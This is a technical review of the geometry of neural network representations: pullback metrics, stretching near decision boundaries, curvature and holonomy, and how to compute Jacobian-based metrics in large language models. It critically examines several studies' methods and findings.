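All the networks so far map one fixed input to one output. A recurrent network receives an input that changes over time and feeds its own activations back into itself. Pellegrino and Chadwick extend the pullback metric to such networks. They begin with their classifier of points on a circle, which does not involve time, and find that the network stretches the circle around the class boundaries only after training.

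Their recurrent networks follow the equation

dx/dt = Wφ(x) − x + Bu(t),

where x is the network's state (one number for each unit), u(t) is the input at time t, W and B are weight matrices and φ is the activation function. Suppose that m numbers determine the whole course of the input, from start to finish. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that the states the network can reach lie on a manifold with at most m + 1 dimensions. The reason is simple. Every run starts from the same state, so the m numbers and the time together determine the present state.

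The dimension m is the number of ways the whole input can vary, which can differ from the number of input channels. A constant input (cos θ, sin θ) uses two channels, but m is 1 because only θ varies from one input to another. The set of all possible Morse code messages has infinitely many dimensions, even though Morse code uses one channel.

The theorem holds for any weights, trained or untrained, so a low-dimensional set of states is not in itself a sign of learning. A better place to look is the metric on that set. Its Jacobian has one column for time, which is dx/dt, and one for each of the m numbers. The latter columns form a matrix A that obeys its own equation,

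dA/dt = (Wφ′(x) − I)A + B(du/dκ),

where κ stands for the m numbers and φ′(x) is the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes. A starts at zero, because the initial state does not depend on the input.

For a single unit with no feedback weight and a constant input u, the state is u(1 − e^(−t)). The entry of G for u is (1 − e^(−t))², which grows from 0 to 1 as the input takes effect. The entry for time is u²e^(−2t), which falls to 0 as the unit settles.

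One of the tasks comes from neuroscience. The network receives two noisy signals, u₁ and u₂, and a cue indicating which one is relevant. At time 10 it must classify the relevant signal as positive or negative. For a fixed cue and noise sequence, the input depends only on u₁ and u₂, so the network's states form a manifold with at most three dimensions, two for the signals and one for time.

Early in the trial, the diagonal entries of G for the two signals and for time were roughly equal. Near the end, the entry for time was close to zero because the network had almost stopped changing. The entry for the irrelevant signal had also dropped a lot, while steps in the relevant signal were long where its value was near zero, which is where the answer changes. Two of the three eigenvalues were tiny compared with the largest. When the cue changed, the network compressed the other signal instead.

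This result extends those for classifiers because the same weights compress a variable in one context and preserve it in the other. In a second task, the network had to store two angles and reproduce them in order. It preserved both during the delay, and during recall it compressed whichever angle was not needed for the current output.

Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that networks with different weights and dynamics can have the same metric, so one cannot tell from the metric how a network achieves the compression. They also treated the noise as fixed when computing the manifold and did not study how the geometry varies across realizations of the noise.

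### How much stretching is inevitable

A classifier has to respond differently on the two sides of a boundary, so any network that solves the task would produce some stretching.

Let h be the activation of the last hidden layer, and let a linear readout turn it into the logit difference w · h + b. Suppose that the logit difference has to change by Δ along some path of inputs. If h moves from h₀ to h₁, then

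Δ = w · (h₁ − h₀) ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h₁ − h₀‖ ≤ ‖w‖ L,

where L is the length of the path under the metric pulled back from the hidden layer. The first inequality holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and the second because no path is shorter than the straight line between its ends. Therefore

L ≥ Δ / ‖w‖.

In the two-class version of the three-unit network, w is (1, 0, 1), with norm 1.41. The logit difference rises from −1.73 at (−1, 0) to 1.73 at (1, 0), so Δ is 3.45 and the path between these points must have a hidden length of at least 2.44. Its actual length is 2.52, so the lower bound set by the readout is nearly equal to the full length.

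If the logit difference must change by Δ across a gap of width δ, the average stretch across the gap is at least Δ / (‖w‖δ). A network must therefore stretch the space between two almost identical inputs with opposite labels, unless its readout weights are very large. This fits the effect of noise in Brandon and colleagues' experiment, where there was less stretching when answers near the boundary were less certain.

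But the bound does not require the hidden layer to stretch distances more near the boundary than elsewhere. A single hidden unit that computes 10x, with a readout weight of 1, classifies numbers by their sign and is almost certain at x = 1, yet it stretches distances tenfold everywhere. Similarly, the lazy networks solved XOR with a hidden metric that was large everywhere.

At the output, by contrast, if a classifier is confident on both sides of a boundary, Fisher pullback lengths must peak somewhere in between. In the one-unit example, a unit step has a length of 5 at the boundary and only 0.07 at x = 1, where the probabilities barely change. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues make a similar point about Nayebi and Ganguli's earlier finding that the Fisher metric on a classifier's outputs magnifies areas near decision boundaries. They write that, for correctly classified points, this is "in some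 sense necessarily true". They studied hidden layers, where the result was not guaranteed.

Even when the readout makes stretching inevitable, it does so only along the path across the boundary. Other directions may shrink, so area is less constrained than length. In Wang's earlier example, shrinkage in one direction cancelled the stretching in another, so area did not grow.

Brandon and colleagues' linear AND network comes close to being an actual case. The determinant of its learned matrix is

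cos²θ₁ cos²θ₂ − (cos θ₁ cos θ₂)² = 0

at every pair of angles. Lengths peak at the edges of the half-circles, yet the learned part of the metric on its own assigns no area to anything. The remainder from the initial weights does add some area, which in their calculation is small when those weights are small. If weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks weights, removed the remainder altogether, areas would vanish while lengths still peaked at the edges.

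In high dimensions, slight shrinkage in the other directions can cancel the effect of the forced stretching on volume. If a boundary made ResNet-34 stretch one direction tenfold, shrinking each of the other 511 directions with non-zero eigenvalues by only 0.45% would leave the volume unchanged. The ridges of high volume that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found are therefore an empirical result, not a necessary consequence of classification.

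They leave open which directions produce the extra volume. It could come from greater sensitivity in one direction, across the boundary, or from slightly greater sensitivity in hundreds of directions. This is worth checking because *Neural Expansion* (2026) finds that training changes the singular values of the Jacobian at the last hidden layer unevenly instead of shrinking them all alike. One could separate the two explanations by measuring both the volume and the length of a step across the boundary at the same points. If both rise by the same factor, the volume adds no information beyond the length.

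### Slices, blended images and generalisation

According to Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, the most important limitation of their study is that they looked only at tasks with two inputs or at thin slices of high-dimensional spaces. A line or triangle between a few images covers almost none of a 3072-dimensional space, so the ridges may look different along other paths across the same boundary.

The researchers acknowledge that the blended images are also unrealistic. The middle of a line between two photographs tends to be close to a decision boundary, but it also looks least like a photograph, so high volume there could be a response to strange inputs rather than to the boundary. The blends of three frogs are evidence against this, because they are just as artificial and the volume hardly varied across them.

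Another test used Dirty-MNIST, a dataset of ambiguous digits from a generative model. A network trained only on clean digits had larger volume, on average, at these images than at clean ones. This supports the hypothesis with more natural images, but the ambiguous digits were also new to the network, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of being near a boundary from the effect of unfamiliarity. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call for a more rigorous study.

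They have not shown that magnification makes a classifier generalise better, which was Amari and Wu's reason for wanting it. They note that a network could overfit its geometry and become too sensitive to small changes in the input, a weakness that adversarial attacks exploit. Amari and Wu's results are consistent with this concern, since magnification in the wrong places, or spread too widely, gave little benefit or did harm.

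More recent evidence is mixed. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) measures a different quantity, the volume of a thin layer of input space around the decision boundary, while varying dropout, which switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, generalisation was consistently best near a local minimum of this volume around the training data. In fully connected networks, the relation depended on the dataset and the training algorithm.

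*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) proves an upper limit on a network's error in regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. One term in this limit shrinks when the network contracts the directions along which the data vary. For data with two such directions, halving the stretch roughly halves the term. This seems to favour less stretching, but magnification could still help if a network contracts most of the space and stays sensitive where the answer changes. Testing whether magnification helps would require increasing it near the boundary of a modern network while holding the rest of its geometry fixed, then measuring the error on new data.

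## Curvature and holonomy

The length of a small step depends only on the metric at one point, whereas curvature depends on how the metric changes from point to point. The metric can change even on a flat surface, because its entries depend on the choice of coordinates. If we describe each point on a flat sheet of paper by its distance r from a centre and its angle θ, the squared length of a small step is dr² + r² dθ², so the entry for θ grows with r. In ordinary x and y coordinates the metric is constant, so the paper has zero curvature. A sphere has nonzero curvature, so no coordinates make its metric constant, even in a small patch. This is why every flat map of the Earth distorts distances.

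One number at each point, the Gaussian curvature K, is enough to describe a surface's intrinsic curvature, which depends only on lengths measured within the surface. K is 0 on a plane, 1/r² on a sphere of radius r, and negative on a saddle. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube leaves K at zero because it does not stretch the paper.

### Why two hidden units give no curvature

Suppose we remove the third unit from the three-unit network, leaving the activations a = tanh(2x) and b = tanh(y). With Euclidean length in the hidden layer, the entry of G for x falls from 4 at the origin to 0.02 at (1, 0). The curvature is zero despite this change, because a and b can serve as coordinates on the input plane, and in these coordinates the squared length of a small step is da² + db² everywhere.

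The same holds for any two units on two inputs, provided that their weight vectors are not parallel and neither unit has a slope of zero. As Zavatone-Veth and colleagues explain, the layer then only changes the coordinates. They also derive the curvature for any number of hidden units. With two inputs, and without the factor that averages over the units, it is

K = −1 / (2 (det G)²) × the sum over all i, j and k of m_jk² m_ij m_ik s_i² s_j s_k c_j c_k.

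Here s_j is again the slope at unit j, c_j is the activation function's second derivative there, and m_jk is the determinant of the 2 × 2 matrix of weights going into units j and k. If two of the three units are the same, one of the determinants is zero and so is the term. Curvature therefore needs at least three different units, and the activation function must bend at two of them. (The 2023 version of their formula is three times too large because of a sign error in the definition of the Riemann tensor. This does not affect the sign of K or the places where it is zero.)

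With the third unit restored, K is still zero at the origin, because the second derivative of tanh is zero there, which makes every term of the sum zero. K is −0.52 at (1, 0) and negative everywhere except at the origin, so the sheet of activations is saddle-shaped.

The argument about coordinates applies whenever the source and target spaces have the same dimension and J is invertible. The source space then has the same curvature as the target space. For example, the Fisher metric makes the set of distributions over three classes part of a sphere of radius 2, whose curvature is 1/4. A three-class classifier with two inputs therefore has K = 1/4 wherever its Fisher pullback is nondegenerate, whether or not it has been trained, so the curvature gives no information about the network.

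### The cost of measuring curvature

G contains first derivatives of the network, and the definition of curvature uses first and second derivatives of G. If the target metric is Euclidean, the network's third derivatives cancel, but its second derivatives remain. The calculation also needs the inverse of G, so it fails if G has null directions and is unstable if G has very small eigenvalues.

The number of quantities grows quickly too. With d inputs, the Riemann tensor, which describes the curvature completely, has d²(d² − 1)/12 independent components. That is 1 for two inputs and 6 for three. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it is

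784² × (784² − 1) / 12 = 31,483,448,640.

Storing the independent components of the Riemann tensor for a single MNIST image would take about 126 gigabytes at 32 bits each, while the 307,720 distinct entries of G would take about 1.2 megabytes. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did not attempt the calculation for MNIST. For small networks they report the Ricci scalar, a single number that measures how the volume of a tiny ball differs from that of a ball with the same radius in flat space, and which equals twice the Gaussian curvature K on a surface.

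In a ReLU network, the metric pulled back from Euclidean length in a hidden layer is constant within each linear region, so the curvature there is zero. With two inputs, a boundary between two regions adds no curvature, just as creasing a sheet of paper does not stretch it. Any curvature is at the isolated points where boundaries cross, and formulas based on derivatives miss it.

### Curvature before and after training

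For very wide networks with one hidden layer and random weights, curvature has an exact formula. With two inputs, the activation function erf(z/√2) and variances of 1 for the weights and biases, it comes to

K = −(π/3) r² / √(3 + 2r²)

at distance r from the origin. K is 0 at the origin, −0.47 at r = 1 and −1.26 at r = 2. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found negative curvature away from the origin for this activation function with any number of inputs above one. For powers such as z² it was negative or zero. They have not shown that every random network is negatively curved, and like the magnification factor in these networks, the pattern depends only on the distance from the origin.

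Training changes the pattern, but nobody has found a simple description of the result. In the networks trained to separate points on either side of a sine curve, the Ricci scalar had some task-related structure by the end of training but was harder to interpret than the magnification factor. *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, an early workshop abstract by Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan, reported that training reduces curvature along decision boundaries. The later paper's abstract repeats the claim about magnification but omits this one.

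Brandon and colleagues found a clearer pattern in their networks that compute XOR on two angles. In rich learning, curvature had large positive peaks near the class centres, where each angle is halfway along its half-circle. In lazy learning, the surface was mostly flat, with small positive and negative peaks in random places.

Brandon and colleagues explain the peaks in the curvature K by folding. The rich networks give almost no weight to the cosines of the angles, so they flatten each circle onto its sine axis. The circle folds back on itself at π/2 and 3π/2, which are the class centres. Brandon and colleagues derive a formula for K with cos⁴θ₁ cos⁴θ₂ in the denominator and conclude that K diverges at the folds. But if the weights on the cosines are exactly zero, the numerator is also zero at the folds. The activations then form a smooth surface parametrised by the two sines, and its curvature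 stays finite up to the fold. At the fold itself, the metric is degenerate and K is undefined.

Small leftover weights on the cosines offer a better explanation of the peaks. Take a linear network with hidden activations

(ε cos θ₁, ε cos θ₂, a(sin θ₁ + sin θ₂)),

where a is the strength of the learned weights and ε is small. When both angles are at π/2, moving either one lowers the third activation, while the other two barely move. The surface is a narrow dome, and the curvature at its top is a²/ε⁴. With a = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000, and halving ε makes it 16 times as large. So the position of a peak reflects the task, but its height depends mostly on how completely training has removed some useless weights. The example also contradicts a remark by Brandon and colleagues that a linear network cannot induce curvature.

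The sign of the curvature is easier to interpret than its size. It is positive where changing either angle bends the surface towards the same side, as on the dome, and negative where the two changes bend it towards opposite sides. In rich networks that learned AND, curvature was negative in one quadrant of the torus and positive in the other three, matching the pattern of correct answers. When Brandon and colleagues added noise to the angles during training on XOR, curvature at the class centres fell, and it became negative beyond a certain noise level. Weaker learned weights could explain a lower peak, but the sign can only change if the surface bends differently.

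### Carrying a direction around a loop

One can also measure an effect of curvature without calculating the Riemann tensor. For example, a traveller starts at the North Pole with an arrow that points south along the Greenwich meridian, and carries it to the equator without turning it. The traveller then walks a quarter of the way round the equator to the east, with the arrow still pointing south, and returns to the pole along the meridian at 90° east. The arrow now points along that meridian, 90 degrees from its original direction, even though the traveller never turned it.

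This leftover rotation is called the holonomy of the loop, and on flat paper it is always zero. The rule for carrying the arrow is called parallel transport. On a surface in ordinary space, one can carry it out in tiny steps, each time moving the arrow to the next point without changing its length or direction in the surrounding space, then projecting it onto the plane tangent to the surface at that point.

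On a surface, the rotation equals the total curvature inside the loop. The loop on the globe encloses an eighth of the sphere, an area of πr²/2. Multiplying this by the curvature, 1/r², gives π/2, or 90 degrees. For a small loop, dividing the rotation by the enclosed area therefore gives approximately the curvature K. The rotation should grow with the square of the loop's radius, because the area does.

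### Holonomy in image classifiers

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, proposed a holonomy measure for image classifiers that does not use a pullback metric. They take 12 points on a small circle in the space of input images and rescale the activations at one layer so that they vary by a similar amount in all directions. For each pair of neighbouring points, they find the rotation that best aligns two clouds of nearby activations. Multiplying the rotations around the circle gives the holonomy, which they express on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1.

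However, the published definition uses the same activations and the same centre for both clouds. The rotation that best aligns a cloud with itself is the identity, so the holonomy is zero for every network, linear or not. Unless the code differs from the published definition, any nonzero value comes from numerical error.

The reported values fit this reading. On MNIST, circles of radius 0.1 gave values of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the first hidden layer and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. In another first-layer test, a circle of radius zero gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than circles of radius 0.001 to 0.02 gave in the same network. When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis used separate neighbours for the two ends of each step, the value rose by about 0.22. The choice of neighbours therefore matters far more than anything else they varied, though they treat the use of separate neighbours as an error to avoid.

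They also report that holonomy correlates with robustness to adversarial attacks across four CIFAR10 classifiers trained in different ways (r ≈ 0.94). The network with the highest holonomy classified 12% of ordinary images correctly but 68% of attacked ones. An attack should not raise accuracy, so something probably went wrong with the training or the test. After controlling for accuracy on ordinary images, the correlations between holonomy and accuracy under two kinds of attack fell to 0.22 and 0.28, and neither was statistically significant.

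### A preregistered test in a language model

Richards measured holonomy in Gemma 2 2B in July 2026 to test whether planes built from meaningful directions have more holonomy than others. The test used planes in the activation space after layer 12 and Euclidean length after layer 13.

The meaningful directions come from a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, about 82 of which are active at a typical activation. Richards cut 390 Wikipedia passages to 64 tokens each and recorded the activation at the last token. These activations were the base points, and Richards used three kinds of plane at each.

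- An active plane contains the directions of two active features. Richards chose the pair with the greatest joint strength among those whose plane J does not nearly collapse.
- A mixed plane combines an active feature with a randomly chosen inactive one.
- A random plane contains two random directions that have nothing to do with the autoencoder.

Richards measured every plane at two in-plane magnitudes, for a total of 390 × 3 × 2 = 2,340 measurements. Before looking at the data, Richards committed in writing to the analysis and to the prediction that active planes would have at least 25% more holonomy than mixed planes.

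To carry a direction around a loop, let D hold the plane's two directions and J_i be the Jacobian at the i-th point of the loop. A direction with coordinates u in the plane has the image J₀Du after layer 13. At the next point the image of the plane has tilted slightly, so usually no direction in the plane has exactly this image any more. The transport rule picks the direction whose image is closest to it, with coordinates

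(J₁D)⁺ J₀D u,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which solves this kind of least-squares problem. Repeating the step around the loop gives a 2 × 2 matrix T that turns the starting coordinates into the final ones. Richards takes the rotation to be

θ = ½ (T₂₁ − T₁₂)

and divides its absolute value by the loop's pullback area.

Active planes had about 25% less holonomy than mixed planes (95% interval 14% to 36%), the opposite of the predicted effect. On a logarithmic scale, the difference, active minus mixed, was −0.294 (95% interval −0.440 to −0.149). It was −0.241 at the lower magnitude and −0.348 at the higher one. Changing the statistical model had little effect on the result. Preregistering the hypothesis and analysis makes selective reporting an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish what the instrument measures.

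Richards also planned to test whether holonomy rises from random to mixed to active planes, which required comparing all three at the same in-plane magnitude. Random planes had much smaller magnitudes than the others, with too little overlap for a fair comparison, so Richards drew no conclusion. The two magnitudes used, 32.28 and 45.00, come from the range shared by active and mixed planes. At the lower magnitude, random planes had about 21% more holonomy than mixed ones, and at the higher magnitude about the same. These figures rely on moving random planes well outside their usual range.

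After the main analysis, Richards checked whether the rotations grow with the area of the loop. If they come from holonomy, the slope of log |θ| against log radius should be 2. Eight loops were each measured at half, one and two times the usual radius, and their individual slopes were between 1.989 and 2.005. Fitting all eight together gave 2.03, so the rotations are not just numerical noise.

### What the rotation measures

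The loop in the plane in layer 12 maps to a loop on a two-dimensional sheet in the activation space of layer 13. At each step, the pseudoinverse projects the direction's image onto the plane tangent to the sheet at the next point. Richards's rule is therefore a finite-step version of parallel transport on the sheet, and it approaches standard parallel transport as the steps get smaller.

But the sheet can be curved even if the whole activation space is flat. Layers 12 and 13 both have 2304 numbers per activation, and J is probably invertible, because a transformer layer only adds to the incoming activation. If so, the argument about two hidden units applies again, and the full pullback metric is flat. Standard transport in all 2304 dimensions would then return every direction unchanged. Richards describes holonomy as measuring how much the space twists, but the experiment measures how much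 the layer bends one flat plane at a time.

The formula for θ introduces a further complication. It reads the rotation from coordinates along d₁ and d₂, but the images of these directions generally have different lengths and are not perpendicular. If the true rotation is a small angle φ, some algebra gives

θ = φ × tr M / (2 √det M),

where M is the 2 × 2 pullback metric on the plane. The extra factor is 1 if the two images are perpendicular and equally long, and greater than 1 otherwise. For perpendicular images, one 2.2 times as long as the other, it is 1.33. A factor of this size in the mixed planes and none in the active ones would produce almost the whole effect, even if the sheets had the same curvature.

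This factor is the same for every small loop in a given plane, so dividing by the area does not remove it and the check on the loop's radius cannot detect it. Richards adjusted for the ordinary angle between the two directions and the contrast stayed at −0.294, so unequal angles are an unlikely cause, but the adjustment does not cover unequal lengths. Multiplying each θ by 2√det M / tr M would settle the matter and needs no new measurements if Richards kept M for each plane.

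Dividing by area can also create a difference in another way. Suppose a loop of a given radius rotates a direction by the same angle in both kinds of plane, but the layer stretches lengths in the active planes by 16% more. The loops in the active planes would then have about 34% more area and 25% less holonomy per unit area. Curvature is rotation per unit area, so this would be a real difference in curvature, but it would come entirely from stretching. Comparing the rotations and the areas separately would show how much each contributes.

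### The remaining explanations

Richards names several other possible causes. Active planes contain the strongest pair of features, and the layer may bend less along strongly active directions. Mixed planes also contain one active feature instead of two, so the comparison is not between planes with meaning and planes without it. The loops in mixed planes may also lie further from natural activations. Two rough measures of this distance explained less than 1% of the contrast's variation between base points, as did the distance by which Richards had moved the loops to match magnitudes. This counts against a simple linear effect of distance, though neither of the two rough measures captures well which activations are natural.

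Of the possible explanations, shear in the transport appears to have the most support. Parallel transport should preserve lengths and angles, but T also stretched and sheared directions. The overall size of T − I explained 40% of the variation in the contrast, but a strong relation was almost guaranteed because θ is itself part of T − I. The symmetric part of T − I, which Richards interprets as stretch and shear, explained 14%, and a robust confidence interval for its effect included zero.

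Some of this shear may come from the choice of coordinates. Even a pure rotation has a symmetric part when we write it using two directions whose images differ in length or aren't perpendicular. The matrix M^(1/2) T M^(−1/2) describes the same transport in perpendicular directions of equal length, so any shear left in it would not come from the coordinates. Shear caused by the finite steps should shrink as we add points to the loop.

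To separate the effects of feature strength and the number of active features from those of meaning, Richards proposes comparing the strongest active pair with another active pair, and matching feature strength across planes. Both comparisons would be more informative with the corrected rotation, because without it a difference in how the layer stretches the two directions could again be mistaken for a difference in curvature.

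## Computing the metric in large networks

Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so G at a single activation has about 17 million entries. Storing them at 32 bits each takes only 67 megabytes, but calculating them takes thousands of passes through the network and must be repeated for each new activation. But most measurements need only a small part of G.

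### Forward and reverse products

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program. In forward mode, it carries a direction v through the network along with the activation. *Hessian-informed, Coordinate Friendly Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Linear Time* (2026) describes this as evaluating the network at x + εv, where ε is a symbol whose square is zero. The coefficient of ε is then Jv, the Jacobian-vector product. In the three-unit network at the origin, with v = (1, 0), the first unit becomes tanh(2ε) = 2ε, because all higher powers of ε vanish. The full product Jv is (2, 0, 1), the first column of J.

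Reverse mode works backwards from a vector u in the target space and gives J^T u. With u = (0, 0, 1) it gives (1, 1), the third row of J. Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, is reverse mode with a single output, the loss. Reverse mode uses more memory per product because, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains, it must store intermediate results for the backward pass, while forward mode can discard them after each layer.

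A Jacobian-vector product (forward mode) or a vector-Jacobian product (reverse mode) takes a small multiple of the compute of one ordinary pass, without forming J. Computing the full Jacobian takes one forward product per source dimension or one reverse product per target dimension, so between two activations of width 4,096 it takes 4,096 products in either mode. *Relative gradient optimization of the Jacobian term in unsupervised deep learning* (2020) notes that neither mode has lower complexity when the dimensions are equal, although reverse mode tends to perform better in practice.

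When the input and output spaces differ in size, computing the Jacobian takes fewer passes if you start from the smaller one. For a task about weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues reduce the output to eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else, so eight backward passes give the whole 8 × 4,096 Jacobian. With a full vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, reverse mode would need a pass for every token, so it is better to compute the Jacobian only up to the last activation and use the formula for the Fisher metric H there.

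### Lengths and areas from a few products

The squared length of v is (Jv)^T H (Jv), so one Jacobian-vector product is enough. The area factor of a plane takes two:

1. Choose two directions d₁ and d₂ in the source space.
2. Compute a = Jd₁ and b = Jd₂.
3. Compute a^T H a, a^T H b and b^T H b.
4. Multiply the first number by the third, subtract the square of the second, and take the square root.

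For x and y at the origin of the three-unit network, this calculation again gives √(5 × 2 − 1²) = 3. Richards measured areas in Gemma 2 2B this way, using two Jacobian-vector products at each point instead of 2,304. The in-plane magnitude requires a third product, Jh.

The trace can also be estimated from random directions. If the entries of v are independent standard normal numbers, v^T G v equals the trace on average. The typical relative error of one draw is √(2/P), where P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues report values of P between about 6 and 34. At P = 6, one draw is typically off by 58% and the average of 100 draws by 6%. Computing the trace exactly would take 768 products.

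### Working with G without forming it

Some calculations involve all of G. Finding the most stretched directions is one, and solving Gx = q for a given vector q is another, which some steering methods need. Both are possible with nothing but products of the form

Gv = J^T (H (Jv)).

Multiplying a vector by G takes a forward product with the Jacobian, a multiplication by H and a reverse product. In the example, the forward product turns (1, 0) into (2, 0, 1), and the other two steps turn that into (5, 1), the first column of G.

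Repeatedly multiplying a vector by G turns it toward the most stretched direction, because each multiplication enlarges the component in that direction more than the others. In the example, starting from (1, 0) gives (5, 1), (26, 7) and (137, 40). The last vector has a slope of 0.292, close to the exact slope of 0.303.

Randomised low-rank approximation finds many such directions at once. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues' method, FishBack, goes through these steps:

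1. Apply G to 70 random vectors. The results lean towards the directions with the largest eigenvalues.
2. Find 70 perpendicular unit vectors that span the results, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Apply G to every column of Q and form the 70 × 70 matrix Q^T G Q.
4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this small matrix, keep the 50 largest, and convert their eigenvectors back to the original space.

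The conjugate gradient method can solve the equation by improving a guess at x round by round, using one product per round. With the usual αI added to G, it needs at most r + 1 rounds in exact arithmetic if G has r non-zero eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues instead solve the equation inside their 50-dimensional subspace, which they can reuse for a new q. But solving the equation involves dividing by the eigenvalues, so the small ones that a low-rank approximation discards matter most. The size of (G + αI)x − q, which takes one more product to compute, measures how far x is from satisfying the equation.

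### What FishBack's approximation costs

Each product with G takes two forward passes and one backward pass, all through only the layers after the intervention. The 140 products therefore take 280 forward and 140 backward passes. Wang and colleagues estimate roughly 280 forward passes, which seems to leave out the backward ones. The 30 steering steps add about two passes each, bringing the total to about 480. Computing the full Jacobian at every step would take 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 products.

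The savings come from four approximations.

- Jv comes from a central difference, (f(h + εv) − f(h − εv)) / 2ε with ε = 0.0001, because forward-mode differentiation conflicts with the optimised GPU code that these models use.
- H includes only the 1,000 most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.
- The method keeps only 50 directions.
- J stays fixed at its value at the starting activation for all 30 steps, while H and q change.

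Wang and colleagues found that recalculating the Jacobian J at each steering step took about 30 times as much computation as holding it fixed, and was less accurate. They attribute the lower accuracy to noise from re-estimating J. If they are right, the noise outweighed the real change in J. The result supports holding J fixed, even though this looks like the riskiest of these simplifications because steering moves the activation away from the point where J is valid. However, a single estimate contains the same kind of noise.

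Their evidence for keeping 50 directions is the effective rank, which equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Its median was between 3 and 6 at every layer they tested in the two larger models. But they measured it inside the 50-dimensional subspace, where it could not exceed 50. In GPT-2 small, where they had the complete spectrum, it rose from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11.

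The spread of the retained eigenvalues is more reassuring, with a median ratio of largest to smallest of at least 2,900 at every layer. With 1,000 tokens, G has at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues, so when the ratio is at least 2,900, the 949 discarded ones add up to at most about a third of the largest. The approximation should therefore be good for most lengths, but less dependable for solving equations.

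### Learned substitutes

Finding a path between activations takes many more passes than computing the metric at one point. Oozeer and colleagues represent a path by 50 points and adjust them for up to 200 rounds. Each point takes eight backward passes per round, so finding one path between weekday activations can take 80,000 backward passes.

In one experiment, a small encoder network replaced the last three layers of Llama-3.1-8B to save time. For weekdays, the encoder turns an activation into seven numbers. It is trained so that the straight-line distance between two encoded activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's corresponding output distributions. The encoder's Jacobian then gives the metric. A pass through the encoder takes about a thousandth of the compute of a pass through the three layers, but the time per path fell only from about three GPU-minutes to 30 seconds,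 not counting the time spent training the encoder.

An encoder can match distances well and still have the wrong Jacobian. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. The 823 training activations for weekdays also differ in at most 822 independent directions, so they don't constrain the encoder's slope in the other 3,274. The exact metric also depends on the prompt, because the later layers attend to earlier tokens, but the encoder receives only one activation.

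For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed paths with the exact metric. Corresponding points on the two sets of paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The difference could be this small because the metrics agree, or because both calculations started from a straight line and barely moved the paths from it. Measuring how far each path moved would show which explanation is right. Oozeer and colleagues did not compare the metrics on their tasks with 22 and 91 classes, where they suspect that the encoder's geometry departs from the model's.

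Their path-finding method recalculates J in each round but ignores how J would change when deciding where to move the points, so it can miss the shortest path. For example, consider two points on flat paper, described in polar coordinates, that are both at distance 1 from the centre and a quarter turn apart. The straight line between them has length 1.41, and the arc has length 1.57. Moving the arc inwards would shorten it by reducing r², the metric's entry for the angle, but a method that treats r² as fixed leaves the path on the arc. Two metrics can therefore give matching paths under this method even if neither path is a geodesic.

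### The Jacobians of three language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They took the last token's activation from each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and passed it through an isolated copy of each layer at 32-bit precision. For Llama's 32 layers, this required 131 million derivative products, but each took little compute because it involved only one layer and one token.

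The isolated layer receives only one token, so its attention weight is always 1. These Jacobians are exact for the layer on its own, but they leave out how a change in the activation would shift attention among earlier tokens when the layer processes a passage.

In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of J was about a million in the first five layers, between a hundred and a thousand in the middle layers, and 100,000 to a million in the last twelve. Fernando and Guitchounts also compared the 64 input directions that each layer's average Jacobian stretches most with the output directions they map to. The overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.016 by chance, rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Late layers therefore largely preserve the directions they stretch most, whereas early layers map them to new ones.

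A simple explanation for the high overlap is the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and so adds an identity matrix to J. Fernando and Guitchounts report numbers that support this explanation, although they say they rule it out. J without this identity matrix shrinks from 0.96 to 0.52 of the size of J over the layers, and its overlap stays below about 0.2. In an untrained OLMo, the overlap was already 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. Training lowered these values to 0.65 and 0.86.

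They then multiplied the Jacobians together to follow a change through to the last layer. In Llama, the effective rank fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers. Gemma's was 5.9 over 42 layers. OLMo's was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. The calculations for Llama and for OLMo's full product kept only 512 singular values, so the figures of 436 and 326 may be underestimates and the real falls may be larger. This study and FishBack use different target metrics, but both find that a few directions account for most of the trace in 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

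A low effective rank does not show that a network has discarded most of its input directions. A map that stretched one direction 200-fold and left the other 4,095 unchanged would have an effective rank of only 2.9, but it would lose no information. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore go too far when they conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end of the network.

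### Eigenvalues and singular values

About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians were complex, which Fernando and Guitchounts interpret as rotation. About 99% would be complex in a matrix of this size with random normal entries, so the percentage alone is not evidence of learned structure.

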